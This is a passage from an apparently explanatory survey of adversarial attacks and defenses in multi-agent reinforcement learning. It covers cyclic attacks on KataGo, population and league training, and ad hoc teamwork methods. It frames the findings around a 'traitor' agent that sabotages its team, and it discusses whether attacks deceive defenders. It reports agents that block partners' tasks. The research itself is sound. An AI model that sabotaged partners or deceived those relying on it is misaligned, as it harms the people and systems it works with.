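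By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

Tseng and colleagues continued the contest against two later networks. The first came from December 2023, after a full year of training on seeded positions. A retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. (The 92% win rate mentioned earlier comes without a search setting, so it's hard to compare with these.)

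The same network was also vulnerable to the gift attack, the only successful attack in the study that did not use a ring. In this attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one back, but the attacker has arranged the board so that doing so would recreate an earlier position, which Go forbids. The attacker therefore keeps a group of stones it should have lost. Training the attack took 6% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective above about 1,000 visits.

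In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attackers to the training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which builds an unusually large ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

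The large-ring attacker needed only 293 GPU-days of additional training, about a quarter of what either of the two previous cyclic attackers had needed. If each patch left fewer weaknesses behind, one would expect each new attack to take longer to find. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker was slow because it had a long training schedule and happened to learn a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. The compute used in a single search is therefore a noisy measure of how hard a defender is to beat.

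### Nine rounds of attack and defense

The developers may have been patching too slowly and with too few examples. To test this, Tseng and colleagues took the 2022 version of KataGo, from before any seeded training, and trained it and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The researchers then froze KataGo and retrained the attacker against it.

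KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It kept beating earlier attackers because its training data included games from every previous round. It remained vulnerable when it searched very little, and even at 256 visits it occasionally lost to attackers that play Go badly.

Some of this training carried over to an attacker that took no part in the nine-round arms race, the cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 network. KataGo got steadily better at beating it over the first four rounds and then stopped improving. The final defender lost only 5% of games to it. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organization FAR.AI, therefore goes too far in concluding that "this robustness does not transfer to unseen adversaries".

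The defender did worse in the adaptive tests. The attacker from the ninth round trained against the final defender and won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This attacker had an advantage over an outsider because it had developed alongside KataGo throughout the arms race, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers that had access only to the finished defender. One started from a half-trained version of the original attacker and leaves many of its own stones in atari (exposed to immediate capture). This atari attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other attacker, which passes on its first few turns, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

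At 4,096 visits, the defense held against both new attackers, while undefended KataGo had lost 97% of games to the attacker trained against it. The ninth-round attacker's success shows that KataGo still had a serious weakness at high search, and a new attacker with more compute might eventually find it. Training curves are a poor way to predict this, because the original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

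The defense also reduced playing strength somewhat. The 2022 version that the final defender started from won 66% of the games between them, with both at 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness might come from its use of a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small areas. The network may have learned a local method for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, and such a method could fail on a ring that stretches across much of the board. Other top Go programs also lose to cyclic attacks, and those with public designs use convolutional networks too.

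A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with this kind of network from scratch, using only self-play games. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits.

The original cyclic attacker had never played a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. That rate is low, but remarkable for an attacker that loses to amateurs. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It also beat a convolutional program trained for comparison, so it was not just exploiting a flaw specific to transformers.

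Tseng and colleagues then set up a ring by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer program at 512 visits gave White an average 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%. Their transformer had only 16 layers, so they don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. But a ring on a board this small is not much larger than the area a program can judge locally, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the mistake.

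### Is the cyclic attack deceptive?

The cyclic attack is closer to deception than the contorted blocker was. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances roughly stands in for a belief, and it stays badly wrong for most of the game. Pelrine's attempts to copy the December 2023 attack by hand also suggest deception. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits. In the game he won, the move that finally endangered the ring was disguised, because it also threatened a valuable capture nearby and would have been natural for a player with no interest in the ring.

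However, every stone in Go is in plain view, and Go programs misjudge rings of stones even in positions that a person has set up by hand. The attack mostly exploits an error that the program would make anyway. KataGo's failures therefore show how a defense can miss variants of a known trick, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a defender could work out that a partner is hostile.

### What the attacks cost

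The table shows how often each attacker won at each number of defender visits. The last column compares the compute used to train the attacker, including the earlier attackers it was developed from, with the compute used to train the defender.

| Defense | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
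| Seeded positions (May 2023) | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| Seeded positions (December 2023) | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Seeded positions (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded positions (May 2024) | Large ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Early passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
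| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer is an exception in the last column because it had much less training than KataGo. Retraining the attacker against it took 409 GPU-days, while training the transformer itself took 563. The experiment therefore shows that changing the network did not remove the weakness, but not that exploiting the weakness took little compute.

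The other shares make attacking look easy, partly because they count the compute used to train the ordinary KataGo network that the defender started from. That network accounts for 21,681 of the final defender's 28,296 GPU-days. Over all nine rounds, training the defender to resist attackers took only 282 GPU-days, while training the nine attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In the last round, the defense took 85 GPU-days and the attack that broke it took another 1,005. Defending against a fixed attack therefore takes much less compute than finding the next one.

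This is more reassuring when the developer can update a program after each defeat, because the attackers then do most of the work and the developer only has to make the patches. If the program has to be safe on release, the developer must find the attacks in advance as well as patch them. A traitor in a team may do all its damage on a single occasion, in which case even an easy patch would come too late.

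It's also unclear how much the defenses increased the compute needed for a new attack. At 4,096 visits they clearly made a difference, since the atari attacker had stalled at a 4% win rate after 1,401 GPU-days. But at 256 visits it was winning more than 60% of games after only 500 GPU-days, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat undefended KataGo. Nine rounds of training had protected KataGo mainly when it could also search deeply. The large-ring attacker took little compute to train and won most of its games even at 65,536 visits, which is another reason to doubt that new attacks need steadily more compute.

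The similarity of the attacks is more troubling. Except for the gift attack, every successful attack on a defended program used a ring. From round to round, the attackers changed the ring's position and size, or the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could find the right defense almost every time, usually by capturing the inner group before the attacker closes in. A person who knows how to stop one version almost certainly knows how to stop them all, but KataGo, which is far better than any amateur at ordinary Go, had to learn to stop them one at a time.

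### Why KataGo had to learn each version separately

Tseng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the defenses generalize inefficiently. Almost a fifth of the games in the arms race were against a cyclic attacker, yet KataGo did not learn a general method for judging rings, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

To see what seeded training changes inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The main differences appeared in a few channels of one layer. Seeded training had altered the activity in those channels in a similar way, so it seems to have affected the part of the network that deals with rings, but it didn't protect against every version of the attack.

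The other explanation is that training had too little variety. Each attacker in the nine rounds started from the one before it, so together they covered a narrow range of rings. Ordinary self-play has a similar limitation, because when both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither gains much by building one, and the positions that would correct the mistake rarely come up. KataGo's improvement against the outside attacker stopped after the fourth round, as one would expect if the later rounds mostly repeated the earlier ones.

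If the main problem is a lack of variety in the training attacks, a large enough collection might eventually protect KataGo, and faster ways of finding attacks would help directly. If the main problem is poor generalization, each new example protects only against similar attacks, and the collection might have to be impractically large. Nine closely related attackers are too few to tell which problem matters more. The two problems also overlap, because a defender that generalizes poorly needs more variety to reach the same level of protection.

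Tseng and colleagues suggest several remedies, including training against a whole population of opponents. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning after its release, so that it can respond while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. But further training can also introduce new faults after the checks are over, which is why developers freeze safety-critical systems.

### Later results

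These figures are for KataGo from 2022 to 2024. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the study did not cover the larger, stronger ones that the developers had just begun to release. The win rates may well differ for later versions.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% with a purely convolutional network to 24% with the mixed one. This suggests that the type of network matters to some degree, but recorded games can't adapt to a new defender, so this is a much easier test than the one the pure transformer failed. Both networks had learned from human games and the convolutional one still did badly, so self-play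 can't be the whole explanation for the weakness. However, expert human games probably contain few such rings either.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar contest in robot software, in which AI coding agents wrote attacks and defenses for a simulated car and a simulated walking robot over eight generations. The defenders adapted to some attacks, but others kept succeeding. In the fifth and sixth generations of the walking-robot experiment, the attackers began to target the new defense itself. Each robot had only one run, so the results can't show how often this would happen. But they illustrate a risk that is mostly absent from Go, where a defense changes how the program plays but adds no new software for an opponent to attack.

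## Does a larger or more varied set of training opponents help?

KataGo's nine attackers were so similar that it learned to handle only a narrow range of rings. Population-based training widens the range by using opponents that were trained separately. In most experiments, this helps the defender handle new opponents. But attackers trained against the finished defender still tend to win, and adding more opponents of the same kind soon stops helping.

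### Why a population might help

In the version that Czempin and Gleave tested, one defender trains with n opponents. The opponents have identical networks and the same goal, and they differ only in the random numbers they start from. The defender trains against all of them while they stay fixed, then they train against the defender while it stays fixed, and the two phases alternate. With a single opponent, this is essentially self-play. (PSRO, by contrast, adds its members one at a time.)

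Czempin and Gleave had two reasons to expect training against many different opponents to help. A new attacker learns in much the same way as the training opponents did, so it will probably resemble one of them. And with enough different opponents, it may be easier for the defender to learn one policy that works against all opponents than a separate trick for each.

Both reasons can fail. An attacker with a different training method or goal may not resemble any opponent in the training population, and a defender may still learn a separate trick for each attack, as KataGo did.

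### Laser Tag and Simple Push

Czempin and Gleave ran adaptive tests in two small games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Each player sees only the part of the grid near it. For each setting, the researchers trained five defenders for 25 million steps. They then froze each defender and trained three new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps.

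Attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to get ahead of a defender trained by self-play, although some of those defenders resisted. Czempin and Gleave then trained defenders against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally made attackers take longer, but the gains were smaller at the top of the range. With 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as much training as they did against the self-play defenders.

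This protection took much more compute than self-play. Every opponent trained for as many steps as the defender, so a population of n takes n + 1 times as much compute. With 80 opponents, training took about 2 billion steps in total, compared with 50 million for the longest attack. Doubling the compute the attacker needed therefore took about 80 times the compute of self-play.

Attackers that kept training still beat the population-trained defenders on average. By the end of training, they did better against these defenders than against the self-play ones, because their results against self-play defenders had started to fall after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against a self-play defender is unstable. A real attacker could stop at its best point, so the time it takes to get ahead is probably a fairer measure, and attackers took longer to get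 ahead of the population-trained defenders. These defenders also varied less in robustness than the self-play defenders, some of which were robust and others fragile.

In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target. The other has to work it out from how the first one moves, and scores by being closer to the target than its opponent. Attacks failed in the original game but succeeded once Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other messages drawn from a set of 50 symbols. The messages had no effect on the game, and an ideal player would have ignored them. But against a defender trained by self-play, an attacker in the informed role scored almost twice as much as the defender's usual opponent did.

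Training against two opponents removed most of this advantage. After 25 million steps, new attackers did about as well as the defender's training opponents had, and after 50 million steps they did slightly better. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 offered no clear improvement over 2, so two opponents gave the defender the full benefit, using three times the compute of self-play.

Simple Push is closer to a test of deception than most games in this research, because the informed player can mislead the other through its movements or messages. Czempin and Gleave suggest that attackers could do this but did not check whether any did. But both players know from the start that they are opponents, as in poker and Stratego.

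To explain the difference between the games, Czempin and Gleave propose that the number of opponents a defender needs depends on how many high-level strategies the game allows. Simple Push has only a handful, while Laser Tag leaves more room for variation in the details. On this view, the size of the game matters much less, because some tiny games have many strategies that need different responses and some visually complex video games have only a few sensible ones. If this is right, population training could remain practical in large environments.

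Two games are too few to establish this, and Czempin and Gleave mention another possible explanation for Simple Push. The weakness in that game appeared only when they added messages, and a little variety may be enough to teach a defender to ignore messages. The question matters for teams because nobody knows how many high-level strategies a traitor has. In the warehouse, a traitor could drop loads or work slowly, but a designer who had thought of only those two strategies couldn't tell how many others they had missed.

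Czempin and Gleave think the extra compute needed to train against a population is often worth it. A company can limit how often outsiders query its system, which limits how much an attacker can train. Continuing self-play after it has converged usually achieves nothing, so a developer with spare compute can use it to train against a population instead. Neither argument is strong if the attacker is a member of the team and can observe its partners continually.

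### Adversaries that push a walking robot

An earlier experiment also found that a few adversaries were enough, but it used an easier test. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to walk while an adversary disturbed their movements by adding a push of up to a quarter of the robot's maximum effort.

They explain the problem with a single adversary using the example of a robot that walks east in a side wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or turns. With several adversaries, one of them can do more damage by blowing from the south, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully whichever way the wind blows.

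With n adversaries ρ₁ to ρₙ, one of which the program picks at random for each attempt, the robot's policy π should solve

max_π min_{ρ₁, …, ρₙ} (1/n) Σᵢ J(π, ρᵢ)

where J is the robot's average total reward. Nothing in this formula rewards the adversaries for being different. For any fixed π they all face the same problem, and if they all solved it perfectly, the average would equal min_ρ J(π, ρ) however many there were. A population therefore has no advantage on paper. Any benefit has to come from the way imperfect learners develop, for example because adversaries with different starting points settle on different winds.

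Vinitsky and colleagues tested their robots against adversaries from other training runs. This is an easy held-out test because the new adversaries differed from the original ones only in their random seeds. Robots trained against one adversary did well against it but far worse against new ones. Robots trained against three did about equally well against the adversaries they had trained with and new ones.

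The three adversaries might have been weaker, so Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the robots with different friction on parts of their bodies. In these tests, a one-legged hopping robot earned an average reward of 472 after training with no adversary, 913 with one, 1,598 with three and 1,565 with five. A two-legged robot also improved, from 5,664 with one adversary to 6,406 with five. The extra adversaries did not help a four-legged robot, which earned 3,206 with one and 3,203 with five.

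For the hopping robot, Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven adversaries, and three worked best. They kept total training fixed, so each added adversary left less training for the others, and a robot can learn bad habits from beating half-trained opponents. Czempin and Gleave avoided this by training every opponent fully, which is why their populations took so much compute. They also suspect that small pushes allow fewer distinct strategies than a two-player game does.

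Vinitsky and colleagues did not train new adversaries against the finished robots, so their results can't show how the robots would do in an adaptive test. They also say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for the improvement. They ask whether a single adversary with a source of randomness would work just as well. If it did, that would be good evidence that the robots need variety rather than multiple adversaries.

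A defender that trains on varied cases for the best average result can neglect some of them. In the same experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues also trained robots with no adversary but with randomly varied weight and friction. This gave the best results for two of the robots, but the two-legged robot scored 3,656 on the final tests, compared with 5,592 with no protection. It had learned to do well at low friction and did badly elsewhere.

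### Depending on familiar opponents

Agents can become dependent on the habits of whoever they trained with, even when every training run uses the same method. Lanctot and colleagues devised a measure of this, which they call joint-policy correlation. They repeated a two-player experiment several times with different random numbers, then paired each run's first player with every run's second player. If D̄ is the average score of pairs that trained together and Ō is the average score of pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

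R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

Lanctot and colleagues used an earlier version of Laser Tag in which a tagged player loses no points, and they added both players' points together. Agents trained in ordinary pairs scored 34.2% less with partners they had not trained with than with their training partners on one map, 62.5% less on a second and 71.7% less on a third. The researchers then trained agents with a parallel form of PSRO, which builds up ten levels of policies, each responding to a mixture of those below. The losses fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. On the third map, pairs trained together with PSRO scored 18.72, slightly less than the 20.15 scored by pairs trained together in the ordinary way.

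Most of the gain came early. On the third map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

In two other games, the losses were close to zero even without a population. The players in these games collected apples or walked to a destination, and neither player depended much on what the other did. Passing a held-out test is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the defender's task hardly involves the other player.

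Swapping players between runs is a held-out test, but an agent that does better with unfamiliar players is not necessarily less exploitable. In a small poker game, Lanctot and colleagues found that agents trained with PSRO or its parallel form won more from a set of fixed opponents than agents trained with neural fictitious self-play, a method that responds to the average of past play. But neural fictitious self-play eventually produced the less exploitable policy. They suggest that their own methods, PSRO and its parallel form, may have given up some precision for an ability to adapt to different opponents.

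### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

A designer can also train opponents specifically to find the defender's weaknesses, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league with three kinds of players. Main agents try to beat everyone, main exploiters train against the main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. An exploiter can be useful even if it is easy to beat. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing the player's flaws.

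The main agents play most often against the opponents they are most likely to lose to. If a main agent beats an opponent with probability w, the league picks that opponent in proportion to (1 − w)ᵏ, where a larger k puts more weight on the hardest opponents. If the league picked all opponents equally often, a main agent could ignore a rare but effective attack with little effect on its average win rate, much as the two-legged robot neglected some levels of friction.

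Vinyals and colleagues tested whether exploiters help in a smaller version of the league. They scored each league by how well its best mixture of players did against other leagues. The score was 6% with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with league exploiters as well. Exploiters clearly helped, but adding them also made the league larger, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of more opponents from the effect of more varied ones.

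The full league trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's AI chips, and saved almost 900 players. During training, the main agents improved against 17 held-out strategies based on human play. The finished program ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But its opponents did not know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the ranking does not measure how well someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

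### Street Fighter and a new exploiter

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the adaptive test that AlphaStar did not face, on a smaller league. They used the fighting game *Street Fighter II*, with both players controlling the same character. They started all their agents from one trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent, then continued training with five methods. Two trained a single pair of players against each other. The other three used populations: fictitious self-play, PSRO and a league modeled on AlphaStar's.

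They then froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. An unexploitable policy would hold the exploiter to 50%. Each table entry gives a policy's figures on the left of the screen, then on the right. A higher rating means better results against the other agents in the study.

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Best rating | Exploiter's win rate |
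|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| One pair | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| One pair, different learning speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League and PSRO training both lowered exploitability compared with the starting policy. Li, Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that training against other learners makes a policy more robust, but the improvement is small, and training a single pair achieved about as much. The league used about 14 times as many steps as the simplest method, yet the exploiter did only slightly worse against the league on the left and slightly better on the right. Results varied by up to five percentage points over three runs, so most of the differences between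 methods could be due to chance.

The league's best policy on the left was rated far higher than the one from a single pair, at 1682 compared with 1082, but it was almost as easy to exploit. An evaluator who looked only at matches between the trained agents would have thought that the league had greatly improved robustness.

People could exploit the policies too. They won fairly consistently by keeping up a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

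This result comes from one game, and the league was much smaller than AlphaStar's and had no human games to learn from. AlphaStar's agents started by imitating people, which gave them a wide range of strategies before the league began. A larger or better-prepared league might do better in the same test. But a win rate of 94% leaves a lot of room for improvement, and there is no comparable measurement from StarCraft to show that a large league would close the gap.

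### Number or variety?

Training against a hundred opponents that all play rock prepares a defender no better than training against one. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, a 2023 paper on methods like PSRO, formalizes this with population exploitability, the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of a population's policies. If a population only plays rock, adding a policy that plays paper lowers this measure, while adding more copies of rock does not.

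Trained populations also contain many near-copies. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained populations of different sizes to control a simulated humanoid, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Going from 8 policies to 64 raised a rough count of distinct behaviors only from 3.76 to 6.97, even though the method pushes policies to behave differently. The average policy was also worse at 64, because each one had less training.

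The most direct comparison between number and variety comes from work on robot control models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) compared two ways of finding situations in which such models fail. One searched for the most failures, and the other also searched for variety. Both found about the same number of difficult situations, but those from the first method clustered around a few arrangements. Models trained on the varied set did better on situations found by other methods, often matching models trained on those situations. In every case, training slightly reduced the models' ordinary performance. The situations were physical arrangements rather than opponents, so they did not adapt to the model.

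Adding more opponents often brought little or no benefit. Two were as good as sixteen in Simple Push, three were best for the hopping robot, and five levels of policies did nearly as well as ten in Laser Tag. *PopGen* (2026) generated training partners for a cooperative cooking game, and the first four seemed to provide most of the variety the game required. The main evidence that numbers alone help comes from Czempin and Gleave's Laser Tag experiments, which used 80 opponents, but the larger population may have helped only because it was more likely to include an opponent that behaved differently.

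Variety also matters for language-model agents. In *MAGE* (2026), one agent learned tic-tac-toe against several kinds of opponents and another against a single search program. The specialist did slightly better against that program, but the generalist reached a perfect record sooner against a stronger version of it that neither had trained on. The generalist also succeeded more often when the mix was evenly balanced between search programs and simpler opponents (67.2%) than when the simpler ones dominated (57.8%).

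But more variety does not always help. *Conflux-PSRO* (2024) argues that rewarding new policies for being different can draw training away from winning. With the same training budget, Zhang and colleagues' version of PSRO produced less exploitable populations than a version that rewards diversity. Adding a diversity reward to their method helped most in a small poker game and had small or inconsistent effects elsewhere.

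A method designed to produce varied opponents can also miss an important attack. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that wins an average of 2/5 of a point against the other three. One method for encouraging diversity trains each strategy against those it already beats. Rock therefore trains against scissors, where playing rock earns a full point and the fourth option only 2/5. The method finds rock, paper and scissors but never the fourth option, which beats all three. A designer could overlook a traitor that does moderate harm in every situation in the same way.

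Opponents trained to search for weaknesses, called exploiters, seem more promising. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), a more varied set of exploiters improved the main agent in a StarCraft league that used much less compute than AlphaStar's. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses when each had a specific goal. Both results support choosing opponents for the different weaknesses they expose.

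The evidence therefore favors variety over number, provided that the opponents are also good enough to punish mistakes. This evidence is much stronger for held-out tests than for adaptive ones. None of these experiments varied number and variety separately and then trained new attackers against the finished defenders, which would be needed to settle the question. Compute also limits how many opponents a designer can train and how varied they can be. *DiffFP* (2025) lists extra compute, sensitivity to tuning and diminishing returns with size as continuing problems for population methods.

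In the warehouse, training against eighty traitors that all drop loads would leave A and B as unprepared for a slow traitor as training against just one that drops loads. Starting the traitors from different random numbers might produce a slow one by chance. But traitors rewarded only for keeping loads off the truck have no reason to hide what they are doing unless A and B already know how to respond to open sabotage. A designer who wants stealthy traitors has to reward some of them for going unnoticed.

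## Does practice with unfamiliar partners prepare an agent for a hostile one?

A traitor is a partner, but most of the defenders discussed so far trained against opponents. Research on ad hoc teamwork studies cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and its methods can now generate partners that expose an agent's weaknesses, much as AlphaStar's exploiters did. Agents that train with these partners usually cooperate better with new ones. But many designers deliberately exclude saboteurs from training, because an agent learns nothing from a partner that ruins every attempt. The agent therefore learns how to cooperate but rarely has to decide whether to cooperate with a given partner.

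### What ad hoc teamwork assumes

An ad hoc agent should do well with whichever partners it meets after training. In J(π, ρ), the team's average score, ρ now stands for the partner's policy. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, express the usual objective as

max_π E_{ρ ∼ ψ} [J(π, ρ)]

where ψ is the distribution of partners the agent will meet. The designer doesn't know ψ, so the agent has to train with substitutes.

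This objective comes with two assumptions. One is that every partner is competent, meaning that the team could reach some minimum score K if the agent played a best response BR(ρ) to that partner:

J(BR(ρ), ρ) ≥ K

The other is that every partner acts in good faith toward the shared task.

The competence condition excludes fewer saboteurs than it seems to, because it measures the team's score, not the partner's contribution. In the warehouse, robots A and B can deliver 20 loads an hour without C. If K is 20 or less, C counts as competent even if it drops every load it touches, because A and B's best response is to leave it out. The condition excludes a saboteur only when the team can't reach K without that partner, so in other cases the assumption of good faith has to exclude it.

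Averaging over partners also gives little weight to rare ones. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) trains the agent against the least favorable distribution of partners instead of an assumed one. On cooking tasks from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, the resulting agents were more robust than agents trained by self-play, fictitious play or best-response learning. This moves toward worst-case protection, but the distribution can include a traitor only if the set of possible partners does.

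### Making strangers to practice with

Adversarial diversity is a way of generating partners that differ in how they cooperate. It trains several policies together and rewards each for scoring well with its own partner and badly with everyone else's. In one version, a population of m policies maximizes

Σᵢ [ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − (λ / (m − 1)) Σ_{j ≠ i} J(πᵢ, πⱼ) ]

where λ sets the weight on mixed pairings. If two pairs succeed separately but fail when they swap partners, they have presumably settled on different conventions, such as passing each other on the left or on the right.

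A mixed pair can also fail because one of its members sabotages the task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen to make and serve soup. In a small kitchen called Cramped Room, agents trained for adversarial diversity scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with other agents' partners. The mixed pairs failed because agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a dish, not because they had learned incompatible ways to cook. When the researchers changed the training to prevent sabotage, mixed pairs also scored 240, so this kitchen seems to have few real conventions to discover.

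The blocking agents unintentionally behave much like traitors, since they cooperate with their intended partner and obstruct anyone else. Most researchers treat this as a fault in the method and try to remove it.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, choose training partners based on the responses the agent needs to learn. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. An agent is prepared for any partner if it can follow every policy in the set and tell which one is the best response to its current partner. The designer therefore needs at least one training partner for each policy in the set.

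One of their games shows why adversarial diversity can miss some of these partners. Two agents walk to the corners of a grid. They score 10 for meeting at either top corner, 8 for meeting at either bottom corner, and 6 if one goes to the top and the other to the bottom. They score nothing if they go to different corners on the same side, top or bottom. The minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner. But an agent heading for a bottom corner still scores 6 with a partner heading for the top, and adversarial diversity penalizes that score. Rahman and colleagues' method, L-BRDiv, adjusts the weights on mixed pairings during training. It was the only method in the comparison that found all four policies. In a foraging game where three objects can be collected in six different orders, it found four or five of the six.

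In principle, a coverage set includes responses to saboteurs. The best response to a robot that drops every load may be to work without it, and a team that trains only with good-faith partners may never need to learn that. Rahman and colleagues argue that methods should not rule out saboteurs, because real teammates may behave that way. But in one of their own test games, they prevented sabotage by removing the information a saboteur would need to recognize whom it was playing with. They also suggest discouraging sabotage in future work.

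### How ROTATE trains an agent

ROTATE looks for partners with whom the agent does much worse than it could. It measures this by cooperative regret, the difference between the best possible score with a partner and the agent's own score with that partner:

CR(π, ρ) = J(BR(ρ), ρ) − J(π, ρ)

A partner that ruins every attempt causes no regret, since nobody could have done better with it. ROTATE's aim is to find

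min_π max_ρ CR(π, ρ)

where ρ ranges over competent partners. Zero regret may be impossible. Suppose two agents must each grab one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they choose different ones. No single policy is best with both a partner that always takes the first object and a partner that always takes the second.

ROTATE alternates between two training phases. In the first, it holds the agent's policy fixed and trains a new partner from scratch to maximize the agent's regret, along with a second policy that learns the best response to that partner. In the second, it trains the agent with partners drawn at random from a collection of the new partner and all earlier ones. Keeping the earlier partners helps the agent retain conventions it has learned.

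Maximizing regret alone can still produce bad partners. Suppose a partner has two actions. If it takes the first, the team scores 5 whatever the agent does. If it takes the second, the team scores 1 when the agent responds correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Only the second action can cause regret, so a partner that maximizes regret chooses it, even though the team then scores at most 1 instead of 5.

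Wang and colleagues therefore add a reward for competence. In the simpler version of their method, the partner maximizes CR(π, ρ) + λJ(BR(ρ), ρ), where λ sets how much competence counts. Let R_max be the best score any partner could achieve with its own best response, and let R_min be the lowest score any partner could inflict on the current agent. Regret is never negative, so the best available total is at least λR_max. The chosen partner's regret can't exceed J(BR(ρ), ρ) − R_min. Together, these facts give

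J(BR(ρ), ρ) ≥ (λR_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

In the example, if λ is 1 and the agent always responds incorrectly, the guaranteed minimum is 2.5. The partner then chooses the first action, because the second could give the team at most 1.

This guarantee applies only from the start of an episode. A partner can satisfy it by playing well with its own best response, even if it is useless in any situation that only the learning agent reaches. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that cooks well but stops for good if anyone comes too close. The robot looks competent with its best response, which keeps its distance. Their full method therefore measures regret and competence from situations that arise with either the learning agent or the best response.

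The test used a game of up to five rounds. In each round, both players choose heads, tails or sabotage. A match scores 1, a mismatch scores 0, and sabotage scores −1 and ends the game. Partners trained to maximize regret from the start of the game almost always chose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, whereas ROTATE's partners almost never did. Partners trained with a competence reward that applied only from the start of the game still chose sabotage 21% of the time on average, even at the highest weight tested.

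### Results with unseen partners

Wang and colleagues then ran a held-out test in five Overcooked kitchens and in Level-Based Foraging, where two agents collect apples on a grid. Each task had 9 to 13 new partners. Some were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, some with an adversarial-diversity method, and others followed hand-written rules.

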